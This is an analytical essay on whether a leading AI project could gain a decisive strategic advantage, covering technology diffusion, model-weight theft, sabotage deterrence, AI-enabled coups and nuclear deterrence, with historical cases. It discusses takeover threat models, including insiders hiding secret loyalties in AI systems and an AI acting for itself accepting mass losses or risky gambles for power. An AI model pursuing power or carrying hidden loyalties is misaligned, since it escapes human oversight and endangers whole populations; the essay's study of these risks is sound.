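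Kokotajlo then realised that he was imagining superintelligent AI in only one country, while Davidson was imagining it in both. He agreed that if Germany, France and Brazil each had a workforce of such AI, diffusion might become almost 100 times faster. So most of the disagreement was about whether the follower would have comparable AI.

The size of a lead depends greatly on how much AI speeds up copying. Suppose human engineers need a year to copy a product, and the leader's research runs 100 times faster than usual. A follower with equally good AI copies the product in less than four days, during which the leader makes another year of progress at the usual pace. If the follower's AI makes its engineers only ten times faster, they need about five weeks, and the leader makes ten years of progress. Without AI, they need the full year, and the leader makes 100 years of progress. In the formula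 for a lead, this is the difference between a high and a low value of r.

There is little direct evidence on how well AI copies. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a finished program and its documentation, and asked them to write new code that behaved the same way. None of the nine models fully succeeded on any program, and the best one passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of the tasks. Having a working example did not make copying easy for these models, though newer ones may do much better. The test is also harder than real copying in one respect. Its instructions, reproduced in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), forbid the agents to look for the original source code, whereas a real imitator would look for it.

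Even a perfect score would not prove Davidson right, because his claim is about relative speed. A better test would time AI agents and human engineers on both inventing a new product and rebuilding an existing one from a finished example. If AI sped up both jobs equally, a follower with good AI would probably keep up.

### What a six-month gap would mean

Davidson imagined a follower with fairly good AI. In his scenario, the US develops superintelligence first, China is six months behind, and European companies use AI from both. Kokotajlo thought AI six months out of date would be very uncompetitive during a takeoff. He expected it to copy products faster than humans do, but more slowly than the leader invented new ones. He based this on *AI 2027*, a fast-takeoff scenario he had worked on. In that scenario, when the leader's AI research runs 100 times faster than normal, a project six months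 behind does not yet have AI that matches the best human researchers.

Davidson then estimated that a six-month gap in that scenario would mean roughly a millionfold difference in effective computing power, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software. He compared this to having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times faster and are much smarter. He agreed that Germany might well be too slow to catch up using Chinese AI.

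Kokotajlo also gave a military example. At 100 times the normal pace, six months contain 50 years of progress, and he asked what Israel could do to the United States with an army from 50 years in the future. But this assumes that the follower is still six months behind at the height of the takeoff. As he had explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a lead in time shrinks when general progress speeds up, unless each project does nearly all of its own research. The 50-year figure therefore cannot be evidence for slow diffusion, because it depends on it.

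Davidson thought followers might still catch up later. He expected the rapid improvement of AI software to run out eventually, after which a follower six months behind would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. The outcome would then depend on how quickly factories and robots multiply. Six months of extra growth makes the leader's stock of physical capital about 1.4 times as large if it doubles every year, and 64 times as large if it doubles every month.

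Kokotajlo expects industrial growth to be very fast and to begin before software progress ends. He thinks the leader would have more than half of the world's useful physical capital by the time anyone else had comparable AI. He also expects the leader to use the months before then to sabotage its rivals, which Davidson considered Kokotajlo's strongest argument. Much of this disagreement depends on how fast automated factories can build more automated factories, and early versions should give some idea of that speed.

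A follower might not need its own AI if it can buy the leader's. If two American developers have similarly capable AI, competition could lead them to sell it to German companies for a wide range of tasks, including adapting American designs. If only one project has superintelligence and it also invents the products others want to copy, it has a strong reason to stop customers from using its AI to copy them. Useful evidence would therefore include how soon developers sell their best models after deploying them internally, and whether they let customers use those models for research that competes with their own.

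The leader would also have technology to copy. ASML, a Dutch company, has a strong monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson thought ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leader, wait six months and deal with the follower instead. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could build its own machines in less than six months by stealing ASML's data or paying ASML's suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted this, because such companies keep their secrets in employees' heads and on computers with no internet connection. He also thought ASML had built up its factories from many years of suppliers' output, which would take months to replace even with much better AI.

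Each of them relies on an assumption that helps the other side. If unwritten know-how and scarce parts would delay even a superintelligence, they would also delay a follower copying the leader's robots, so copying would speed up less than Davidson claimed. If AI could reproduce ASML's work in a few months, a follower with good AI could also copy quickly.

### Fewer people who could talk

Kokotajlo also expected fewer leaks because, once AI systems do the research, the number of people who know the important secrets should drop to zero. A human spy cannot join a staff made up entirely of AI systems, and Kokotajlo thought it would be much easier to stop AI systems from leaking than to stop an entire industry of people.

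Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline sharply. But he thought they accounted for only a small part of diffusion, and that what OpenAI had sold and published about o1 mattered more. He admitted that spies might be unusually important in AI.

"Zero" is probably too low. Someone has to set the goals, guard the building and deal with the government, and these people would know something worth leaking. AI systems are also stored as files, so an intruder who copied the files would have the systems and everything they know. Kokotajlo's prediction can be tested by counting how many employees have access to the main secrets as AI takes over more of the research. If he is right, the number should keep falling. If it stays the same because people have to check the AI's work, there will be about as many potential leakers as before.

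### Whether a project can afford to keep its secrets

A leader that keeps its discoveries to itself also gives up income. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's original essay in 2019, Christiano argued that companies let others use their inventions because they get paid, and that the money pays for more inventions, so a project that refused to do this would fall behind its normal competitors. For example, if two projects each start with $10 billion a year, and one doubles its budget every year by selling its technology while the other relies on a fixed grant, after three years the first has $80 billion a year, eight times as much as the second. Christiano added that if the secretive project's technology were far better than everyone else's, it could have taken over the world just by selling products.

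Christiano also thought that if spying speeds up less than research, the case for secrecy weakens, because spying becomes less important relative to everything else and there is less reason to give up trade to protect against it. Kokotajlo replied that spying would become more important, because each success would be more rewarding than ever.

One reply was that a company can sell its AI's answers and hide the design, as Google does with its search engine. This works only to the extent that customers cannot learn how to build the AI from those answers, and distillation lets them learn some of it.

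Kokotajlo's own answer was that a government could tax an economy that was booming thanks to publicly available AI, and use the money to fund a project that published nothing. The project's budget would then grow as fast as the AI industry, so it would not be outspent in the way Christiano described.

Christiano disagreed less with this version, since he thought major countries could pull decisively ahead, and could do so faster as progress sped up. He doubted that a company could, because it would already need a large fraction of the world's spending to have more computing power than all the others combined. He thought a company that large would be more like a coalition of states.

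His objection would look much weaker if developers that kept their best models to themselves could raise money as quickly as those that sold them. They would have to keep doing so through several years of rapid growth, since Kokotajlo agreed that hoarding loses money in the long run.

### What a stolen file would transfer

So far, the follower has had to copy the leader's technology piece by piece. Stealing the model weights would give it the results of years of work at once. *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* (Schneider and Mittelsteadt, about 2023) contrasts AI with industries that depend on precision manufacturing. It argues that Chinese companies have struggled to build competitive airliners despite generous state support, but that algorithms are simple to learn from. It quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that a state would succeed in stealing his company's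 weights if that were its top priority.

Such a theft would undermine Kokotajlo's argument about human-speed copying, because the follower would then have AI as good as the leader's. Suppose the leader's research runs at 100 times the normal pace, and a follower six months behind steals the weights and gets them running within a month. Its lag falls from six months to one, or from 50 years of progress at the normal pace to about eight. If it has as many chips as the leader and uses them equally well, it can keep up from then on.

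Commenters in 2019 disagreed about how long a slower team would need to learn to use stolen source code as skilfully as the leader. One thought that even three years might not be enough, let alone four months. Another expected this learning to speed up along with innovation, because automated testing and tuning would handle much of it. Stolen weights should be easier to use than stolen code, at least until the thief tries to build a better model.

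Open-weight models offer a way to measure how hard it is to build on a stolen model, since outsiders already have the files. If other teams can use them to build clearly better successors within weeks, a theft would probably let a follower keep up. If that takes them a year, the thief would have a powerful model that would soon be out of date.

### AI in attack and in defence

The weights may also become harder to steal. By 2025, Kokotajlo was fairly confident that a leader further into takeoff than its enemies would become much harder for them to hack, because they would be attacking with older AI than the leader used for defence.

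Better AI may not be enough to protect the leader, because an attacker needs only one unguarded way in. A rival could also break in before takeoff, when both sides have similar tools, and keep its access. Researchers could test how much protection a lead provides by having older models attack systems that newer models defend, and gradually widening the age gap. If attacks by models six months older than the defenders nearly always failed, Kokotajlo would probably be right. If they often succeeded, the leader could not count on keeping its weights secret.

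### A thief with fewer chips

Even a perfect copy of the leader's model is less useful to a follower with fewer chips. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power can run about a tenth as many copies at once. If research speed fell in proportion, the follower would make 10 years of progress in the time the leader made 100.

One commenter on the 2019 essay compared this to the age of battleships, when a better design gave a navy little lasting advantage because every country with enough infrastructure switched to it and the arms race started again. The commenter expected serious gaps in AI to come from infrastructure too, since a few leaked algorithms would not close them.

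Kokotajlo ran into the same problem in 2025 when he tried to show that a small country could outgrow the world. He imagined Israel six months ahead in AI with 5% of the world's computing power, and the United States with more than ten times as much. He then dropped the example because he thought the US, with so many chips, would catch up "pretty fast". So a follower with more computing power might overcome a lead that would otherwise be decisive.

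Schneider and Mittelsteadt thought a lead in chips was more secure than a lead in algorithms, but still unreliable. They described American export controls as porous, because Chinese companies could smuggle chips or use data centres abroad. They also conceded that obtaining large numbers of chips illegally might be difficult. A country might therefore obtain enough chips to run a stolen model but not enough to match the leader's research.

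How much this matters depends on how much computing power speeds up AI research. Two equally skilled teams could have the same model while one has ten times as many chips. If both progressed at nearly the same rate, a thief with modest resources could be a serious competitor. If the team with fewer chips progressed at a tenth of the rate, the owner of the most chips would pull ahead even after everyone had the same model.

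## Arguments over whether governments and rivals could respond in time

Governments and rivals could also slow the leader down, even if their own AI is worse. But they would have to notice what is happening, agree on a response and carry it out before the leader becomes too strong to stop.

### A century of technology in ten years

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The computing power for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and efficiency gains each year let developers run about ten times as many copies of an equally good model on the same chips. AI's potential research effort therefore grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does a tiny share of the work. Once AI does as much research as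 humans, another year of growth at that rate would make the total about 13 times as large.

The estimate assumes that both trends last until then. Extra thinking also helps less where experiments are slow, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect more acceleration in mathematics and computer science than in drug development. A leader might get far ahead in software well before it did in weapons that need physical tests.

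They illustrate such a decade by replaying the century after 1925 at ten times the speed. In this version, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the United States drops the bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

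MacAskill and Moorhouse expect "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up while people think, talk and learn at their old pace and many institutions keep their fixed schedules. If everything sped up equally, the same history would take less time. They compare asymmetric acceleration to a century in which technology advances normally but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

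Some decisions made under this pressure would be hard to reverse. A company or country with a temporary lead might buy up scarce minerals and sites for power plants, file huge numbers of patents, or influence regulations in its favour. The leader might no longer depend on its lead by the time a government understood how large that lead was.

However, rapid progress also leaves the leader's own president or chief executive with less time to consider each development, as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Asymmetric acceleration helps the leader only if it can use its new technology with less deliberation than others need to respond to it.

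The worry that laws adapt too slowly to new technology is about a century old. In *Social Change* (1922), the sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in technology and the adjustment of laws and customs to it. One of his examples was factory machinery, which injured American workers for decades before states passed laws to compensate them. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma: nobody knows what harm a technology will do while it is new and easy to change, and by the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Legal scholars call the gap between technology and regulation the "pacing problem", and MacAskill and Moorhouse think a technology explosion would make it ten times as severe.

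The dangers of factories changed slowly enough for the law to catch up. But a late response to a decisive strategic advantage may be worthless, because the leader could ignore it. In a fast takeoff, governments might also have only a few months between learning what to regulate and losing the chance to regulate it.

### A takeover from inside the state

Governments rely on soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse to obey. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI gradually replaces them, describes two ways this restrains a government. Security forces may overthrow a government that treats them or their communities too badly, or stand aside while someone else does. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance might let a government stop protests before they grew large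 enough to matter.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, considers how a small group could use AI to seize a state. Leaders could have AI systems built to be loyal to them personally. Insiders at a developer could hide a secret loyalty in systems that the army or the civil service then trusts. A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems, leaving everyone else with nothing comparable to defend themselves.

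*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how to govern internal deployment, describes a hypothetical case in which an executive at an AI company and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of the company's next system before anyone else. Without proper oversight, they could begin to use it to gather power for themselves. This would need only a handful of conspirators, so there would be fewer people who might talk than in an ordinary coup.

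Such a group would need a lead only over its own government, not the whole world. If it succeeded, it would gain that government's army, budget and powers over industry. This would weaken much of Christiano's objection that a company is too small to win, because the company would then control a major country. The coup would also remove the main overseer. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the plotters might already hold office, in which case the people responsible for oversight would themselves be abusing the technology.

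But the plotters' AI would need weapons to control, and if the army had automated few of them, soldiers could still arrest the plotters or refuse to help them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a company could build an automated force from scratch, but this would take very fast-growing factories, and other people would probably notice what the factories were making. The danger would therefore be much greater if armed forces gave AI control of their weapons before independent experts had systems that could check it for hidden loyalties.

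### If slow institutions also slow the leader

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, do not expect rapid progress in AI research to transform society at the same speed. In their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology, they describe a long series of stages between a more capable model and its effects on the world. Developers have to turn the model into useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws often have to change. Each stage has its own speed limits. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

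Narayanan and Kapoor expect these limits to hold even if AI learns to improve itself, because many of them lie outside the AI. A model cannot get a building permit or reorganise a ministry by rewriting its own code. They also stress that their argument does not depend on AI progress slowing down, so an impressive new model is not evidence against it.

Slow institutions would therefore hold back the leader as well as its overseers. Suppose a developer's AI designs a much better military drone in a week, but the army needs two years to build a factory, test the drones and train people to use them. Rivals then have two years to find out about the drone and respond. Designing 30 times as many weapons would give the army more options without getting any of them into use sooner.

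The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* against the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. Even if most of society adopted AI slowly, a leader in AI could still use its own models internally without waiting. An army that thinks its country is in danger may skip procedures that would delay a hospital's adoption of AI for years.

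Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, writing that an attacker can cause harm without the slow process of organisational adoption. A leader might therefore be able to disable a rival's data centres soon after its AI became good enough at hacking. Ruling the rival's country would take far more people, equipment and time, so the "normal technology" argument is a better reason to doubt sudden conquest than sudden sabotage. But a leader that could keep its rivals' AI research shut down would not need to conquer them quickly.

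Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to Derek Thompson, an American journalist who agrees with them that AI will change the job market slowly but is much more worried than they are about its dangers. He writes that if the arguments about superintelligence are right, the first country with self-improving AI might gain a lasting advantage in global power. He also thinks the risks can justify extraordinary restrictions on what AI companies may sell.

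Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in "resilience", which means making likely targets such as hospitals, power grids and small government agencies harder to attack and quicker to recover. They note that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders gained from them because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did.

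Resilience would reduce what a leader could do with a given lead. But the defenders in this example had the same tools as the attackers, and a leader hoarding its best model would not share it with them. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, none of which the American federal government is good at. Resilience would therefore depend on institutions that move more slowly than the technology, although they could at least start preparing before takeoff.

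### Deciding before the emergency

A government can decide some of its responses in advance. A law that took two years to pass could still require a developer to admit inspectors within a week of AI taking over half of the developer's research. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some measures, such as agreements to share power after very capable AI arrives, are possible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion. Afterwards, the winner would have little reason to agree.

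They also suggest spreading data centres and the main parts of the chip industry across several democratic countries, and ensuring that many parties keep access to the best AI. Such measures would not depend on anyone noticing an emergency. A leader that needed computing power in four countries would have to keep all four governments content the whole time.

Regulators who make rules in advance face the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, because they don't yet know what they are regulating. Kapoor and Narayanan give encryption as an example. The American government expected criminals to use encryption software, so it restricted exports and proposed that all such software should give the authorities a way in. Courts and the executive later undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

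Choosing a trigger for a response is also hard. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) that even the automation of AI research is gradual, with no clear beginning. A developer could add computing power in small steps, none big enough to cause alarm. A trigger such as the automation of half of the research also depends on a number that only the developer can measure, so inspectors would probably have to be inside the company before the emergency as well as after it.

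### Overseers with AI of their own

Regulators could also use AI to read a developer's records, look for suspicious activity and compare possible responses. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building AI tools now to improve decisions, and removing bureaucratic obstacles that make it hard for governments to use advanced AI. They add that better surveillance could help expose a group plotting a coup, though it would also help an authoritarian government find its critics.

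They still expect human brains and institutional schedules to limit the speed of good decisions. Suppose a regulator takes 100 days to respond to a problem, with 80 days of analysis and 20 days of meetings and votes. If AI makes the analysis 100 times faster, the response takes about 21 days. In that time, a developer whose research runs 30 times faster than usual makes about 1.7 years of progress, compared with more than eight years if the regulator has no AI. Better AI would hardly reduce the delay further, because meetings and votes take up 20 of the 21 days. The regulator would have to shorten those, and rules agreed in advance are meant to help it do so.

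A regulator would also need good AI from a supplier it could trust. If the developer kept its best model to itself, the regulator would have to use an older model to inspect the work of a newer one. If the developer supplied its best model, the regulator would be relying on the company it was supposed to check. Giving independent auditors access to the best models would help with the first problem, but those models could still have hidden loyalties.

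### Sabotage by rival states

Rival states can act without first passing a law. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would respond to a rival's attempt at AI dominance by sabotaging it. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises the argument, a state that builds superintelligence can threaten its rivals if it keeps control of it and endangers everyone if it doesn't. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case, and the threat of sabotage might be enough to deter it.

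A follower may need years to build AI comparable to the leader's, but it can sabotage the leader's data centres with weapons it already has. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe the leader as an easy target. Data centres for the most advanced AI are hard to put underground because of their size and heat, most AI companies have weak security, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all of this would take time and money that the leader could have spent on research.

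Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes attacks that China might use against an American project, from hacking and covert sabotage of cables and power connections, through the assassination of researchers and conventional missile strikes, to nuclear explosions. China might also claim that it had planted hidden code in American models, which might make the United States afraid to use them in its armed forces, whether or not the claim was true.

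Responding in time depends on knowing what the rival is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to several critics on this point. Jason Ross Arnold argued that states cannot observe each other's AI progress well and that a sudden advance might surprise them. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues warned that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. David Abecassis thought that fully automated AI research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving no time to respond.

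Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have this last stage taking months to years, and that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts their proposals. They recommend inspections, ways to verify where chips are, and regular talks about which activities would provoke an attack. They also think a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, for example, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

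Their answer about time is plausible if takeoff lasts for months, but their answer about visibility is weaker. Even if poor visibility is a problem in every race, it still makes sabotage harder. A foreign government can see a huge data centre, but it cannot tell from the outside whether the AI there is answering customers' questions or doing research at 30 times the usual pace. Inspections would help, though a leader that expected to win would have a strong reason to refuse them.

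Delaney thinks China would probably notice an American takeoff that lasted months to years. A much faster takeoff might surprise China, and a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. He adds that spying on a project is easier than predicting what an unprecedented technology will do. Influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence, so even accurate reports might not alarm them.

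He breaks the argument into three steps and estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones hold:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- China then delays American AI development by at least six months through sabotage (about 60%).
- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. The second step already includes a six-month delay, so Delaney's figures imply a 42% chance of the delay and a 25% chance that the United States also gives in. These are one person's judgements, but they show that even someone who takes sabotage seriously does not expect it to work reliably.

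A six-month delay to the leader would let a follower six months behind catch up, if the follower's own research continued. But the United States would probably retaliate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, so Delaney thinks China might have to offer to slow down too.

Delaney notes that people who want sabotage to remain possible should oppose the strongest protection for AI developers, because weaker security lets rivals see the developers' work and makes cyberattacks more effective. The same weaknesses would also help rivals steal the model weights. A leader that fixed them would be harder to copy or stop. But Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to treat a heavily protected project as a sign of hostile intentions, which could provoke an attack before the project was finished.

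### Nuclear weapons as a limit on any lead

Winter-Levy objects that a much larger economy does not protect a country from nuclear retaliation, and this would apply even to a leader that overcame all of these obstacles.

The leader could remove this threat only if its AI helped it find and destroy the enemy's warheads, prevent their launch, or shoot them down in flight. Partial success would not be enough. Suppose the enemy has 300 warheads and the leader has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. On average three would get through, and the chance that none does is only about 5%. For a 90% chance that none gets through, the leader's chance of missing any given warhead could be no more than about 1 in 2,850.

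Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could do this. A state can keep the computers that control its nuclear weapons off every outside network, which makes them hard to hack. He thinks swarms of tiny drones that block missile launchers with small explosions would probably miss some launchers, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads ready for use. Such attacks are also hard to rehearse, since the leader could not test one on the real arsenal without giving itself away.

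Hendrycks and Khoja are less confident that nuclear deterrence would survive. They mention better missile defences, new kinds of drones and extremely destructive cyberweapons, but they think the leader's main advantage would be developing and fielding one breakthrough after another faster than anyone else. The calculation above would also not apply to a method that disabled the enemy's whole command system at once, because the warheads would no longer fail independently.

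The leader could combine several methods, such as a first strike and missile defence. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that with an effective missile defence, a country could strike first without destroying every enemy weapon, because it could intercept the few that remained. If the first strike destroyed 95% of 300 warheads, the defence would have to stop the other 15. But defending a large country takes a lot of equipment, and rivals could probably see the leader installing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a state that expected to lose its deterrent might attack while it still could. Rapid industrial growth could also let the rival build many more warheads, if it had access to similar factories.

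Surviving warheads could inflict heavy losses on a state seeking domination without necessarily stopping it. Delaney distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from an "overwhelming" one, which would let a state get its way with almost no harm to itself. A government prepared to lose some of its cities might have a decisive advantage without an overwhelming one. Most governments would not accept that loss, but an AI system acting for itself, or a small group in a well-protected place, might care less about the cities.

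Nuclear weapons also don't protect against a takeover from inside. If plotters used AI to seize the government of a nuclear-armed state, they would control its arsenal, so nobody could use it to threaten them.

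## Historical cases of technological secrets and leads

Governments have often tried to keep important technologies to themselves, and historians can date a few famous cases fairly exactly. These cases show how long each secret held, how it got out, how long the follower then took to use it, and what the leader gained in the meantime.

### British machinery and the workers who understood it

New spinning machines gave Britain a large industrial lead in the late eighteenth century, and Parliament tried to keep them in the country. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists the laws. A 1718 Act was already meant to stop foreigners from luring skilled workers away. Acts from 1774 onwards banned the export of textile tools and machines, and a 1786 Act extended the ban to equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather. Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 and ended the ban on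 exporting machinery in 1843.

Foreign governments and merchants sought skilled workers as well as machines. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, John Holker, a political exile born near Manchester, spent decades collecting English tools and samples for the French government and persuading English workmen to move to France. *Economic Independence*, an article on American industry after the revolution, describes the societies Americans founded from the 1780s to attract skilled immigrants.

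Samuel Slater, the best-known emigrant, had served an apprenticeship in a Derbyshire mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines. He memorized the designs and sailed to America in 1789 without revealing his trade. The Rhode Island merchants who hired him already owned copies of such machines, but nobody there could make them work properly. Slater had a mill running by the end of 1790. Arkwright had opened his first water-powered mill in 1771, so the United States was about 19 years behind, but it needed only about one year once Slater arrived. A German merchant had copied Arkwright's mill even sooner, opening one near Düsseldorf by 1784.

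The merchants' experience with useless machines was typical. *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, from the industrial history encyclopaedia Grace's Guide, notes that buying machinery or learning a design was often not enough, and that those trying to catch up wanted experienced British engineers and workers to come in person.

Britain had trouble stopping skilled workers and machines from leaving the country. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a set of notes on Jeremy's research, describes smugglers who loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. A British consul in Philadelphia carried his reports to a British ship himself to keep American merchants from intercepting them. Jeremy also quotes Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler who swore a false oath to get out of England with his tools. Jeremy concludes that the bans became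 increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce.

Even so, Britain remained the world's leading cotton manufacturer for more than a century after Slater's mill opened. It had more trained workers, better supply networks and more customers than its competitors, and it kept these advantages when designs leaked. The lead helped to pay for the world's largest navy, but it did not stop Germany and the United States from industrialising within a few generations. Many British manufacturers had opposed the bans because they lost foreign sales and expected other countries to try harder to build their own machines. Their complaint about lost sales resembles Christiano's objection to hoarding, that a secretive project gives up income.

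### The Dreadnought and the German response

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) uses HMS Dreadnought as an example of a weapon that was easy to copy. The ship, which joined the British fleet in 1906, had turbine engines, was armed almost entirely with very large guns, and had the firepower of two or three older battleships.

The idea of an all-big-gun battleship was hardly a secret. Japan and the United States had thought of it before Britain built one, and the German navy had known about it since 1903. German shipyards nevertheless continued with obsolete designs until late 1905. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy, feared that bigger ships would cost too much and break up the political coalition that voted for his budgets. He also obstructed German research on turbines. Better spies would not have helped him, since he ignored what the navy already knew.

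Once the German navy changed its mind, it moved quickly. Its first ship of the new type entered service in 1909, about three years after the Dreadnought. Gilli and Gilli estimate that Germany took three to five years to catch up, although it had only a little over a decade of experience building modern warships. A British company set up a turbine factory in Germany, and by 1910 or 1911 German companies without foreign partners were making turbines that were sometimes better than British ones. Germany was already ahead in some of the other industries it needed. Six inches of armour from Krupp, the steel company, gave about as much protection as eight inches of British armour. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets.

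The Dreadnought design gave Britain a lead of about three years in one type of ship, but it also made its large fleet of older battleships obsolete. Military Strategy Magazine uses the term "Dreadnought effect" for cases in which a new weapon does the most damage to the established forces of the country that introduces it. Britain stayed ahead of Germany because it built more of the new ships. An AI developer with far more chips than anyone else could similarly weaken its own advantage if it found a method that needed few chips and the method leaked.

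### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, hid its work from nearly all of Congress, but not from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, and Ted Hall, who was 19 when he offered to help the Soviets, each gave them the design of the plutonium bomb. Both acted mainly out of political conviction. Altogether, spies handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material and small physical samples.

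The spies were hard to catch partly because the project's security officers were busy with other things. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, worried that Congress would discover its enormous budget and cut it off. The FBI and army intelligence, which shared the job of finding spies, were hostile to each other. American and British investigators identified Fuchs only in 1949, from decoded Soviet messages. The American government never prosecuted Hall because it did not want to reveal that it could read those messages.

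The secret of the American atomic bomb leaked before the bomb was built. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August, which showed physicists everywhere that such a weapon worked. Within days of Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, which Soviet engineers used as a checklist of problems to solve. Even so, the Soviet Union did not test its first bomb until 29 August 1949.

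Most of those four years went into mines, reactors and chemical plants. The simplest kind of bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, but uranium-235 is difficult to separate from ordinary uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up much of the world's best ore, which made this route slower and more expensive for the Soviet Union. The ore it had was good enough for making plutonium in a reactor, but plutonium needs a more complicated design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of it from all sides. Fuchs and Hall supplied this design, so stolen information partly defeated a policy of controlling materials. A thief could similarly weaken controls on AI chips by stealing a method for getting the same results from worse chips.

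Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without them by 1951 or 1952, about two or three years later than they did. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, is less sure that the spies saved any time. Soviet scientists checked and rechecked everything they received, because the documents might have been an American trick and the programme's leaders had reason to fear execution if the first test failed. Gordin accepts that the spies removed a lot of uncertainty, especially because two of them had independently delivered the same design.

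Even a small saving of time may have mattered. In 1948 Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared the Americans would intervene. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he expected the Soviet atomic bomb to keep them out.

### Why the American monopoly did not become domination

For 49 months, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It had 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, about 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. The monopoly was almost over by the time the arsenal became large.

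Delivering the bombs was also difficult. In 1948 the US Air Force had only about 30 aircraft fitted to carry them. These were propeller-driven bombers that would have had to fly a long way over Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union was introducing jet fighters. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated what would happen if the bombers reached 70 Soviet cities. It expected about 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30% to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity, and concluded that this would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The country had just survived a war that killed about ten times as many of its people. One participant in Grace's reading group pointed out that the Soviet army could also have responded by occupying Western Europe.

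American leaders did not want such a war in any case. In 1946 they proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international body linked to the United Nations. The Soviet Union refused because the communist countries would have been outvoted in it. Another of Grace's readers suggested that a government would probably not take a gamble with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of being destroyed, but an AI system that did not mind risk might. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world with the bomb, a small group inside the country would have found it very hard to do so.

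Of these obstacles, the shortage of bombs probably has the weakest parallel in AI. Every bomb needed its own uranium or plutonium, and factories took years to produce enough. A developer can copy a finished model in minutes and run it on all the chips it owns. But it would still need a way to turn thousands of copies into power over other countries, and delivery and will could be as large an obstacle as they were in 1945. The nuclear monopoly is good evidence that an enormous lead in one weapon can be worth much less than it seems if the holder cannot yet make or deliver enough of it.

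### A secret that held and made no difference

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, suggests that mathematical inventions may resemble AI more than bombs do, because they need no new factories. His example is public-key cryptography, which lets people send each other secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message to them, and keeps private a second key that unlocks it.

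James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, realised in 1970 that public-key cryptography was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept their work secret until 1997.

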